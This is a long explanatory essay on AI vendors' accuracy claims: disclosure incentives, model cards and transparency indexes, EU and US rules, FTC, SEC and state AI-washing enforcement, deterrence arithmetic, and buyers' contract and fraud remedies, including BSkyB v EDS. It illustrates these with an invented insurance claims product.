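Many vendors don't know how accurate their product is on a buyer's work. Presto sold Hi Auto's technology without understanding how much human help it needed. Because of this, vendors who know their results are poor can stay silent without buyers assuming the worst. Suppose only half of the vendors in the example have tested their systems. Buyers can't tell whether a silent vendor has no result or a bad one, so they should assume the average accuracy of all silent vendors, which is about 77%. Vendors who have tested and scored below that will keep quiet. Half of all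 vendors are then silent because they haven't tested, and another 21% are silent because they scored below the average. Even if nine in ten vendors have tested, buyers should still assume a silent vendor is about 70% accurate, well above the worst case.

A law that makes vendors publish all their test results would stop them hiding bad ones, but it would also weaken their reason to test. In the example, buyers would learn the true accuracy of a vendor that tests, which averages 80%, and would assume 80% for a vendor that doesn't. Testing would cost the vendor money and, on average, gain it nothing. So a disclosure law should require testing as well as publication.

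On the second premise, Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's boast of being the best in the world. An accuracy figure is more like the diamond's weight if the buyer has cases with known answers to test it on, but published AI scores are often hard to check. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a score, and 96.5% of the results examined lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce them. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time. Different setups probably explain much of that, but readers can't confirm it from incomplete reports.

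When buyers can't verify quality, Grossman expects sellers to offer a warranty against something easier to observe, such as a car breaking down, and buyers to distrust anyone who offers less than full cover. An AI vendor could refund an insurer for every wrong payment its system makes. The insurer would still have to find those payments, and customers rarely report being overpaid.

Evidence from other markets also suggests that silence doesn't always count against a seller. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites research that found top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings, and restaurants with the best hygiene ratings don't display them. Middling schools and fairly good restaurants disclose more, perhaps to distinguish themselves from worse ones. A famous AI developer may likewise feel it has nothing to prove, and buyers may agree.

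Disclosure can be expensive for a seller even when the document costs little to produce, because rivals and lawyers can use a frank list of failures. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, suggest that companies report their models' capabilities more readily than their risks because capability scores help sell the product, while reported risks could invite lawsuits.

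In *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, Dye (2017) finds that heavier penalties for silence can backfire. In Dye's model, a seller who hides an estimate of an asset's value owes the buyer damages if caught. The seller discloses less often as the damages rise or as detection becomes more likely. A plausible reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller is silent. Because the model covers the sale of a single asset, the result is a reason to design penalties carefully, but it does not predict how software sellers would respond.

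### What the existing instruments make sellers state

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. A card names the developer, version and date, describes the training, gives performance measures, and lists the intended users, the intended uses and the uses the developer advises against. The format is generally voluntary, and *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the format does not prescribe how to link each capability to the benchmark, prompts and scoring behind it.

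Large developers publish system cards with major releases, describing a model together with its tools and safeguards. The cards deal mostly with catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse. An insurer can learn from a system card whether a model helps people write malware, but probably not how often the model misreads an insurance claim.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating capability claims, though only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the seller to supply instructions that state:

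- the system's intended purpose
- the level of accuracy it reached in testing and that the deployer can expect, with the measure used
- known or foreseeable circumstances that could lower that accuracy or create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, its performance on particular groups of people and the input data it needs
- the human oversight it needs, its expected lifetime and its maintenance

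Article 15 requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy throughout their life, and sellers to declare that level in the instructions. Since a seller can't declare an accuracy it hasn't measured, the Act in effect requires testing too. It sets no minimum score, and sellers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance. In July 2026, an amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. These duties might not apply to our insurer's system at all, because the high-risk list includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not claims handling.

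California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the AI models that use the most computation. With each new model, they must publish a report on its intended uses, languages and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The law defines that risk, roughly, as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

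SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer made reasonably and in good faith. Sellers of most products are tempted to overstate what a system can do, whereas developers discussing catastrophic risk are tempted to understate it, for instance by announcing that a model cannot help build a biological weapon when its tests suggest otherwise. The ban doesn't cover a vendor who exaggerates how well its software reads invoices.

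The White House accord of September 2026 adds outside auditors. The companies agreed to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check them, an independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to receive the reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have agreed to hire the auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The pledges are voluntary, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish.

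These auditors will do little for an ordinary buyer. The controls they assess concern cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models breaking into systems they shouldn't, and the four commitments don't include publishing the results. An auditor could approve every control at a developer even if all its vendors were overstating their accuracy.

### How much sellers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives AI developers one point for each of 100 pieces of information they adequately disclose. In the latest edition, from December 2025, 13 companies averaged 41 points. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Twelve of the 13 disclosed tests of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much of the test material was also in the training data.

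The average score was 58 in 2024, but much of the fall since then may come from a harder test. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the indicators and left only nine unchanged. Participation is better evidence that transparency has declined. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the centre behind the index, reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74%. One company that refused said that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for firms focused on business customers. Yet the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all have that focus, which suggests that sellers disclose more when their buyers ask.

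Products built on the models reveal less about testing. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined 30 widely used agents available at the end of 2025:

| What the seller made public | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Results of its own safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

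Sellers of agents for business workflows disclosed the least, with no public information in 66% of the safety fields, compared with 44% for chat products. They mostly offered data security certificates instead. These can show that the vendor keeps a customer's records safe, but not whether the agent updates them correctly.

Staufer and colleagues counted only public information, so some sellers may disclose more to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry and received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

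Sellers also publish scores more often than limits. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90% of 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, included evaluation metrics, but only about 60% listed uses to avoid. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found a significant gap between providers' performance claims and the results of independent deployments.

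### A one-page claim record

Most of these documents describe a model, but a buyer needs to know about a product doing a particular job. A vendor could provide that information on one page by stating each part of a complete claim and adding the facts that sellers most often leave out. Here is an example for ClaimSort, an invented product for home insurers.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | ClaimSort 2.1, running on a model released on September 3, 2026 |
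| Task | Decides how much to pay on home insurance claims |
| Kinds of case | Routine: one loss, one policy, typed form. Unusual: everything else |
| Conditions | Standard setup with no tuning for the client; claims in English, up to 20 pages |
| Measure | A payment is wrong if two senior handlers, who haven't seen the system's answer, agree on a different amount |
| Result | Wrong on 6 of 600 routine claims (1%) and 80 of 400 unusual ones (20%) |
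| Uncertainty | Plausible ranges: 0.5% to 2.2% for routine claims, 16% to 24% for unusual ones |
| Test | October 2026. Two insurers picked the claims at random from their files. The vendor had not seen them and ran the test once |
| Human labour | Contractors retype handwritten forms, which are 12% of claims. Without them, the system gets 31% of unusual claims wrong |
| Known failures | Often pays twice when two policies cover one loss. Overpaid in 52 of its 86 errors. Gave no warning in 61 of them |
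| Not tested | Injuries, suspected fraud, claims in other languages |
| Next test | When the model changes, and by April 2027 at the latest |

Our insurer, which saves money by checking claims when the error rate is above 5%, could plan its staffing from this page. The highest plausible error rate for routine claims is below 5%, and the lowest for unusual claims is well above it, so the uncertainty doesn't change which claims the insurer should check. If the vendor had published only the 20% figure, a cautious insurer might have checked every claim and spent $240,000 a year more than necessary.

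Separate results for routine and unusual claims matter because the mix varies between insurers. The system gets 8.6% of claims wrong when 40% are unusual, but only 2.9% when 10% are. A vendor that tested it at an insurer with 10% unusual claims could truthfully advertise 97% accuracy, and one that tested it only on routine claims could advertise 99%.

Sellers have little practice in disclosing human labour. *ES-Trace* (2026) checked 26 model cards, including many for code-writing models, against 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, and found that they largely neglected the aspects concerning workers. That research covers how companies build their models, but a buyer also needs to know who keeps the product running. A vendor that dropped ClaimSort's contractors to save money, for example, would raise the error rate on unusual claims by half. Article 13 requires sellers to describe the oversight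 that the deployer's staff should provide, but doesn't mention work by the seller's own staff.

The entry about overpayments tells the insurer to sample paid claims itself and not wait for complaints.

### Objections to disclosure

System cards are long and technical, so it is fair to worry that nobody will read a record like this, and most users of ClaimSort will probably never see its page. But one careful reader in a purchasing department can protect a whole company, and specialists can read on everyone's behalf. Free Systems' *Model Cards* has turned AI labs' model cards into trading cards so that people can compare models and spot gaps in the safety evidence. Even an unread record does some good, because the vendor has to either test unusual claims or invent a number to fill in that result.

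Sellers will also game any test that helps them sell. The record can't prevent this, but it makes the most harmful methods harder to hide. Suppose a vendor secretly ran ten tests on different samples of 400 unusual claims and published the best result. It would report an error rate of about 17% instead of 20%, which wouldn't change the insurer's decision. Choosing easy cases is much more effective, as the 97% and 99% figures show, so it matters more who picked the cases than how many times the vendor tried. A vendor could still lie about either, but it would have to make a specific false statement rather than just leave something out.

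The objection that disclosure protects vendors from lawsuits is harder to answer. If ClaimSort pays a customer too little, the vendor can point to its 20% error rate and blame the insurer for not checking. Between those two companies, this is often fair, since an insurer that knew the rate chose to skip the checks. But it is unfair to the customer, who never saw the record or agreed to the risk. It is also unfair to the insurer if the vendor's salespeople were promising 99% while the record was on a back page of the website. A vendor should therefore put the record next to any figure it advertises and give buyers a copy before they sign. It should get no credit for a record that contradicts its advertisements.

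Small firms may be unable to afford all this. At $5 a claim, checking ClaimSort's 1,000 test cases costs $5,000, which is trivial for a large vendor but noticeable for one with two customers. Automation can help with the writing. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) used a language model to draft cards from existing material, and the sections scored lowest when the researchers withheld the paper describing the model. That suggests the method works only if someone has already done the testing and written it up. A small vendor can honestly enter "not tested" wherever that is true, at no cost. Size also doesn't explain who discloses at present, since Writer and AI21 Labs scored far above Google and OpenAI in the transparency index.

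### Outside tests and trials on the buyer's data

A record is more credible if someone other than the vendor ran the test. An outside tester can compare several products on the same cases and publish the results for every buyer. A buyer's own trial shows how one product handles that buyer's work.

Suppose 200 insurers are each considering the same five vendors. If every insurer tests all five on 500 of its own claims, at $5 a check, together they spend $2.5 million. An outside tester could instead run each product on 5,000 claims for $125,000, and each insurer could then test only its favourite, for $2,500. The total would be $625,000, a quarter as much, and testing the favourite on new claims also corrects for the winner's curse.

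Outside tests are a poor substitute for the second step when performance varies between buyers, as it did between hospitals for Epic's sepsis model. Outside testers also don't always document their tests well. Reuel and colleagues compared results that both a developer and an outside party had reported, and found that the outside parties had filled in 16.6% of the fields needed to reproduce the results, while the developers had filled in none. Buyers should also ask who controls the full report, since it may be the vendor, as it was with Evolv.

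A vendor usually knows when a buyer is running a trial. It can assign its best engineers, or have extra contractors correct the output, and withdraw them once the buyer has signed. The insurer can guard against this by continuing to test after launch. Each week it can mix a few claims with known answers into the ordinary queue, where neither the vendor nor its contractors can tell which ones they are.

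## Legal penalties for false or unsupported claims

A vendor that advertises an accuracy figure it never measured is breaking American law, even if the figure turns out to be right. The FTC set this rule in a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn remedy. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* explains that an advertiser violates the FTC Act by making a claim without a reasonable basis, whether or not the product works. The law is strict, but most payments by sellers for AI overclaims have been small, and a dishonest vendor could often expect to profit despite the penalty.

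### What makes a claim deceptive

Under the basic test in the FTC's policy statement (FTC, 1983), a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that would affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was misled.

The FTC considers how reasonable members of a claim's intended audience would understand it, so it would judge an advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. If reasonable customers could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. This matters for accuracy figures because a buyer can easily take "98% accurate" to mean that 98% of a detector's flags are right. Sellers are not liable for unreasonable misunderstandings, such as the FTC's example of a customer who thinks that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

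Correct information further down the page may not make up for a false headline, because many readers stop at the headline. A seller can also break the law by attracting a buyer with a deceptive claim, even if it tells the truth before the buyer pays. So a vendor whose salespeople promise 99% accuracy can't count on a lower figure in its contract to protect it.

The claim must also matter to the buyer's choice. This is seldom hard to show for AI products, because the FTC presumes that buyers care about any explicit claim and any claim about a product's purpose, performance, safety or cost.

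Under a policy the FTC attached to a 1984 decision, a seller that writes "tests prove" must have the tests. If the advertisement mentions no particular evidence, the seller still needs a reasonable basis for its claims. How much evidence that takes depends on factors including the harm a false claim could do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of gathering evidence and the amount experts would expect. A vendor of software that checks drug doses would need far more evidence than a vendor of software that suggests recipes. Because cost and benefit both count, a small firm can make a modest and useful claim without paying for a clinical trial.

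A vendor that advertises 95% accuracy without having tested anything breaks the law, even if a later test gives 96%. But the FTC often considers it inappropriate to bring a case over a claim that later evidence proves true. In practice, the rule mostly affects sellers whose claims fail when checked, as Workado's did.

### Where puffery ends

The FTC generally ignores exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously. Here is how it would probably treat three sentences from a vendor of software that handles insurance claims:

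- **"Claims handling, reimagined"** is puffery. No test result could contradict it, and no insurer would cut staff because of it.
- **"Works like your best claims handler"** could go either way, depending on the rest of the advertisement.
- **"Pays 99% of insurance claims correctly"** is a factual claim. The vendor needs the evidence before the advertisement appears.

In 1978 the FTC rejected a seller's argument that calling a television antenna an "electronic miracle" was puffery, because the phrase made the grossly exaggerated claims around it more believable. By the same logic, "works like your best claims handler" is probably harmless on a conference banner, but next to a table of the salaries an insurer could save, it means that the software can replace experienced staff. Calling the claim an opinion doesn't protect the vendor if the vendor doesn't honestly hold that opinion or if customers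 would reasonably take it as fact.

The National Advertising Division, an industry body that reviews advertisements but can't enforce its decisions, has repeatedly found AI companies advertising features they haven't released, showing demonstrations that the product can't consistently match, and basing productivity claims on users' impressions (Fleischaker, 2026, *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*). METR's first trial showed how unreliable such impressions can be.

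### The FTC's AI cases

In September 2024, the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply (FTC, 2024). *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses* (2024), a client note from the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes four of them as traditional deception cases, especially about get-rich-quick schemes.

One of those four was against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and never hired lawyers to check its work. In letters to people who commented on the settlement, the FTC distinguished this unsupported claim from others that it called false or misleading, such as a promise to check a small business's website for legal violations using only the customer's email address. ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't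 deliver on promises* reports that the company settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The final order, which the FTC approved in January 2025, requires DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and bars it from advertising, without evidence, that its service performs like a real lawyer.

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the FTC alleged that Growth Cave, which sold business opportunities, promised software that would "automate nearly 100% of the process" of setting up and running an online course, even though users had to do some of the work by hand. The FTC put customers' losses at nearly $50 million, mostly because they never earned the promised income. The settlement bans Growth Cave's co-chief executives from selling business opportunities and from making misleading statements about AI.

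Air AI sold a phone agent that it said could "do the entire job of a full time agent" with no training or management. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that the agent often could not place calls, book appointments or take down an email address, and that customers had to write answers in advance to every question a caller might ask. One customer paid for the right to resell the agent and spent months preparing a demonstration for a building company. He never showed it to the company because the agent read out parts of its script that were not meant to be spoken, hung up on people and invented answers.

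The FTC estimated that Air AI took about $19 million from entrepreneurs and small businesses, charging up to $100,000 for a licence. Air AI had guaranteed refunds, but in August 2024 one of its owners told customers that the company was completely out of cash, and it continued to sell licences after that.

The "Active Listening" case of May 2026 concerned a product that didn't exist. Cox Media Group told small businesses that AI would pick up relevant conversations through smart devices and use them to target advertisements. The FTC alleged that Cox and two smaller firms were instead reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. The firms also said that consumers had agreed to the listening because they had clicked through their apps' terms of service. The FTC noted that collecting voice data this way would have been illegal if the product had worked. The final orders last 20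 years, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026).

DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts this as the FTC's thirteenth AI-washing case since 2024, and seven of the last eight involved claims made to other businesses. Fleischaker counts more than a dozen cases in 2025 alone. The counts probably differ because lawyers disagree about whether to include the many get-rich-quick schemes that mention AI only in passing. Both agree that the cases have shifted towards business customers, who get the same legal protection from the FTC as consumers do. But the buyers in the Air AI and Cox cases were mostly small firms, so these cases are weaker evidence of how the FTC would treat a vendor that misled a large bank that has its own testing team.

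### Why the FTC withdrew the Rytr order

The fifth case in Operation AI Comply was against Rytr, whose writing assistant could generate customer reviews. The FTC objected that subscribers could use it to post fake reviews, and the 2024 settlement banned Rytr from offering any AI service that writes reviews. In December 2025 the FTC set aside the settlement order because it decided that the facts in its complaint did not show a violation and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the FTC's first action to implement the White House's AI Action Plan, which called for the agency to review its past orders.

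The reversal in the Rytr case did not loosen the rules on capability claims. The complaint was about what subscribers might do with Rytr's tool, and the FTC said it would continue to pursue companies that deceive people about what their AI can do.

Five months later the FTC used a similar legal theory against the two smaller firms in the Cox case. It charged them with giving Cox the means to deceive its customers by supplying misleading marketing materials and sales pitches. DLA Piper considers this a traditional use of the doctrine. It matters for AI developers and vendors because they often write the slides that an integrator shows to clients. A vendor that supplies a false accuracy figure could be liable even if it never speaks to the final buyer.

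### A hospital error rate

State governments can enforce their own laws against deceptive advertising. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' conditions for staff in at least four Texas hospitals. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Attorney General found that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived the hospitals.

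A claim that the severe error rate is below 1 in 100,000 is hard to support. To be 95% confident in it, someone would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of work, or more than 12 years for one full-time reviewer. The rate also depends on what counts as severe and on whether it is measured per sentence or per summary. If each summary had 40 sentences, an error in one of every 100,000 sentences would mean an error in one of every 2,500 summaries.

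Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate, Healthcare Dive reports. The company paid nothing, but it agreed to disclose how accurate its products are and to make sure hospital staff understand how far to rely on them. According to Fox, in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*, for five years Pieces must either explain what its advertised measures mean and how it calculated them, or hire an independent auditor. These terms would help a hospital more than a modest fine, because the hospital could work out how many summaries its doctors need to check.

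### Misleading investors

The SEC polices what companies tell investors. It announced its first AI-washing settlements with two investment advisers (SEC, 2024). Delphia claimed from 2019 to 2023 that it used clients' data and machine learning to pick investments, although it had no such capability. Global Predictions falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, and neither admitted the findings. Presto, which sold the drive-thru system that relied on hidden workers, paid no fine.

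Albert Saniger, the founder and former chief executive of the shopping app Nate, could go to prison if he is convicted of defrauding investors. Nate supposedly used AI to complete purchases on any website. Federal prosecutors in New York announced the charges in April 2025 (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). The SEC sued him at the same time, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million with false statements about AI (SEC, 2025). The app's automation rate was "effectively zero", according to the indictment (Inside Retail's *Nate CEO charged with fraud, used human workers instead of AI*). Prosecutors allege that hundreds of workers in the Philippines completed the purchases, that Saniger told employees to keep this secret, and that Nate opened a second call centre in Romania after a storm hit the first (CBS News' *Former nate CEO who used human workers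 instead of AI*). To convict him, prosecutors would have to prove that he lied knowingly.

Investors can also sue, and Fleischaker reports that they have brought several AI-washing suits against public companies in 2026. They have to show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that they lost money when the truth came out. If a company's share price falls by $3 on that news and investors who bought at the inflated price hold 10 million shares, their claim could be worth up to $30 million. That is far more than DoNotPay or Delphia paid, but a vendor with no outside shareholders doesn't face this kind of suit.

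### Britain and the European Union

Since April 2025, Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, has been able to rule that a company misled consumers and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. In the EU, national authorities enforce a common ban on misleading consumers. Omissions can mislead buyers as much as false figures, and in 2025 Italy's competition authority investigated the Chinese developer DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly that its chatbot can invent information. It closed the case after DeepSeek promised better warnings.

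These consumer rules give little protection to an insurer that buys software for its own business. Britain and the EU have separate laws against misleading advertising to businesses, but a disappointed company is more likely to rely on its contract.

### Does overclaiming pay?

A seller who cares only about money would make an overclaim whenever:

gain from the overclaim > chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

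If a seller stands to gain $2 million from overclaiming and has a 2% chance of being penalized, the penalty has to exceed $100 million to deter it. The 2% is a plausible guess. DLA Piper counted 13 FTC cases between September 2024 and May 2026, so if 650 sellers overclaimed about AI in that period, each had a 2% chance of facing the FTC. There were probably more than 650, which would lower the chance, since Gartner estimates that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors selling agents are genuine. State regulators and private lawsuits raise the chance of a penalty.

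The table shows what some sellers had to pay, and the largest gain that a 2% chance of paying it would cancel out.

| Seller | Amount paid | Gain cancelled out |
|---|---|---|
| Cox Media Group | $880,000 | $17,600 |
| Delphia | $225,000 | $4,500 |
| DoNotPay | $193,000 | $3,860 |
| Global Predictions | $175,000 | $3,500 |
| Air AI | $50,000 | $1,000 |

Air AI's settlement with the FTC includes an $18 million judgment, but the court papers suspend all but $50,000 of it because the owners can't pay. That $50,000 is about a quarter of 1% of what the company took from customers. Growth Cave's $48.6 million judgment was also partly suspended, though its owners have to sell a multimillion-dollar house, a Rolls-Royce and a Ferrari. Mondaq's *FTC Shuts Down AI-Driven Business Opportunity Scheme* describes another suspended judgment, of more than $15.7 million, that takes effect again if the defendants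 lied about their finances.

Even full payment wouldn't have been enough to deter false claims. At a 2% chance of being caught, Growth Cave's whole judgment would offset a gain of only $972,000. These judgments are mostly meant to return customers' money, and a seller who at worst has to give back what it took doesn't lose money by trying.

Larger penalties would do little to deter small firms. A start-up with $5 million can't lose more than that, whether the judgment is $10 million or $100 million. To deter it from an overclaim worth $2 million, the chance of losing everything would have to be above 40%.

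Ordinary software vendors often pay little or nothing for a first offence. The FTC could seek money from Air AI because the company had allegedly broken specific rules on telemarketing and business opportunities. If a vendor has only made a deceptive claim, DLA Piper explains, the FTC must win an administrative case and then sue in federal court to get money, unless the vendor agrees to pay. Workado, for example, paid nothing. A second offence is much more expensive, because each violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088. If a court treated 100 misleading sales pitches as separate violations, the penalties could total $5.3 million.

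The calculation overstates the temptation in some ways. The gain should include only the profit that an honest claim wouldn't have earned. If an honest claim would have earned $1.5 million of the $2 million, the gain is $500,000 and the necessary penalty falls to $25 million. A seller facing a case also pays legal fees and loses customers, and a ban can end the owners' careers in that line of business. Prison is a serious threat to rich and bankrupt founders alike, but prosecutors can use it only against people who lied knowingly.

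Modest penalties may still push careless sellers to test their claims. Suppose a vendor believes its 99% figure but has never tested it, and privately admits an even chance that it is wrong. If a wrong figure carries a 2% chance of an $880,000 payment, the vendor's expected loss is $8,800. Testing the figure on 1,000 insurance claims at $5 each costs $5,000, so testing is cheaper. That reasoning fails if the vendor expects to be treated like Workado, or if it would rather not know the result because a bad one would cost it sales.

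Very large penalties would discourage honest claims too. Suppose a careful vendor's evidence has a 5% chance of being judged inadequate, the chance of enforcement is 2%, and the penalty is $100 million. The vendor would expect to lose $100,000 by publishing a claim, so it would not publish claims that brought in less than that in extra sales. Buyers would then miss out on systems that could have helped them.

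Raising the chance of a penalty avoids part of this problem, because a smaller fine that most firms can pay would then deter the same overclaim. The FTC is unlikely to manage that alone with only two commissioners in office. Competitors may be better placed, because American law lets a company sue a rival over false advertising that costs it business. An honest vendor that keeps losing contracts to a rival advertising an impossible accuracy figure has both a reason to test the rival's product and the expertise to do it. But the vendor would usually have to prove that the figure is false, while the FTC only has to show that the rival lacked evidence for it.

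## Who pays when a system falls short of what was promised

Regulators' fines punish sellers but seldom cover a business buyer's losses. The buyer usually has to claim compensation from the seller, and the contract may limit the amount.

Suppose our insurer hired an integrator that charged $300,000 a year and promised that the system would get only 1% of insurance claims wrong. The true rate was 8.6%. The insurer trusted the promise, checked nothing for a year, and spent $860,000 correcting the errors. Including the fee, the system cost the insurer $1.16 million.

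### Four claims a buyer can make

An express warranty is a factual promise about a product that forms part of the sale. American states apply the Uniform Commercial Code to sales of goods, and under it a seller can give a warranty without using the word or meaning to. "Gets 99% of claims right" would count, but vague praise, known as puffery, would not. A demonstration can also create a warranty that the delivered product will match it, which is risky for a vendor that shows only its best recording out of ten. If the product falls short of the warranty, the seller is liable even if it was careful and sincere. But courts disagree about how far the Code covers software, especially software that buyers rent online. *Can You Sue When Artificial Intelligence Fails?*, a page by the plaintiffs' law firm The Lyon Firm, states that products also carry an implied warranty that they will do their ordinary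 job. Software vendors routinely disclaim this implied warranty.

A seller breaches a contract by failing to deliver what it specifies. The breach is easy to prove if the contract includes the 1% figure and a way to measure it. But many service contracts promise only reasonable skill and care, and an integrator can meet that standard and still deliver a system that gets 8.6% of claims wrong.

Damages for breach of contract or warranty are meant to put the buyer where it would have been if the promise had been true. In that case, the insurer would have paid $300,000 in fees and $100,000 for errors, so by this measure it lost $760,000.

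Misrepresentation is a false statement of fact that persuades someone to sign a contract. Since 1967, sellers in England have had to pay damages for a misrepresentation unless they can prove they had reasonable grounds to believe it was true. The FTC's rule on evidence for claims is similar. Many American states make it harder for a business with a contract to recover purely financial losses caused by a careless false statement.

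Damages for misrepresentation are meant to put the buyer where it would have been if it had never signed the contract. Using only staff would have cost the insurer $800,000, so by this measure it lost $360,000. If it can show that it would otherwise have paid a rival the same fee for the narrower plan, in which staff check the unusual claims, it would have spent $560,000, so its loss would be $600,000.

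Fraud is the hardest claim to prove. *Kevin Kulak v. Itshak (“Itzik”) On, et al* (McCormick, 2026), a decision by the head of Delaware's main business court, lists five elements: a false statement, knowledge that it is false or reckless indifference to the truth, intent to make the other person act on it, justified reliance, and a resulting loss.

Kevin Kulak lent $250,000 to a start-up whose investor presentation described a phone app that served as a "fully autonomous exercise coach" for people with muscle and joint problems. One of its two founders admitted under questioning that the company had no working product at the time. Her brother, the company's president, said he was "not a technical person". McCormick found this reckless, because anyone asking investors for millions should at least find out whether the technology works. The founders argued that the statements were about the future,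 but they had written them in the present tense, with no warning that the app was unfinished.

Kulak was an investor, but a client suing for fraud in Delaware would have to prove the same five things. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) describes the decision as a sign that Delaware courts won't always excuse AI claims as puffery. Spoken promises can also be grounds for a fraud claim. *Chancery Holds Specific Oral Statements About Post-Closing Plans May Exceed Mere Puffery*, by Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, describes a March 2026 dispute over the sale of a company in which a Delaware magistrate refused to dismiss fraud claims based on oral statements.

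### Clauses that limit what a buyer recovers

Software sellers commonly cap their liability at the fees the client paid over the previous year. Under that cap, the insurer could recover at most $300,000 of its $760,000. Contracts often also exclude categories of loss such as lost profits or expected savings, even though profits and savings are usually the main reason for buying an AI system.

A disclaimer limits what the seller promises, for instance by stating that it supplies the software "as is". Some disclaimers go further and assign losses to the client. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear any losses that its AI agent causes.

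An entire agreement clause provides that only the written contract counts. If the 1% figure appeared only in a salesperson's email, this clause can keep it out of the contract, and the insurer may have no breach to sue over. A misrepresentation claim can survive because it concerns what persuaded the insurer to sign. So sellers often add a statement that the buyer did not rely on anything outside the contract. English courts enforce such a statement only if it is reasonable, and never to protect a seller from its own fraud. In Delaware, a clear statement of this kind can defeat even an experienced buyer's fraud claim about earlier promises.

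### BSkyB v EDS

In 2000 the British satellite broadcaster Sky was losing customers and wanted to replace its four old customer-management systems with one. It had told the financial markets that the new system would take 12 months. EDS, an IT contractor that Hewlett-Packard later bought, won the contract over PricewaterhouseCoopers after promising a working contact centre in about nine months.

The contract, signed that November, set a budget of £47.6 million, a launch date of July 31, 2001, and completion by March 2002. The project missed its dates, and Sky took over as integrator in March 2002. By Sky's account, the system was not complete until March 2006 and cost about £265 million. Sky sued for £709 million.

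Sky won mainly because EDS had misrepresented its planning. EDS had said that it had properly analysed how long the work would take and had reasonable grounds for believing it could finish on time. It later accepted that its statement about time was false. SCL's *BSkyB v EDS* (2010), by two barristers who specialise in IT, summarises the finding of the judge, Vivian Ramsey, that nobody at EDS had worked out which tasks the launch required, put them in a credible order, or calculated how many people they would need.

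To prove fraud, Sky also had to show that someone at EDS had known this. Joe Galloway, the managing director who led the bid, said he had believed in the dates. The law firm DWW (2010) describes internal emails in which staff who would deliver the project urged the sales team to be more realistic. Ramsey found that Galloway had fitted the schedule to the date Sky wanted, despite strong objections from colleagues, and that he knew the result was "a marketing/sales ploy for the client". According to The In-House Lawyer, the false statement about time appeared in both EDS's response to Sky's invitation to tender and Galloway's correspondence with Sky, and Sky relied on it in choosing EDS.

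Galloway testified that he had an MBA from a college in the US Virgin Islands. Sky's barrister showed that the college was only a website by obtaining the same degree for his dog, Lulu, which received higher marks than Galloway. Ramsey therefore decided not to believe anything Galloway said without other support.

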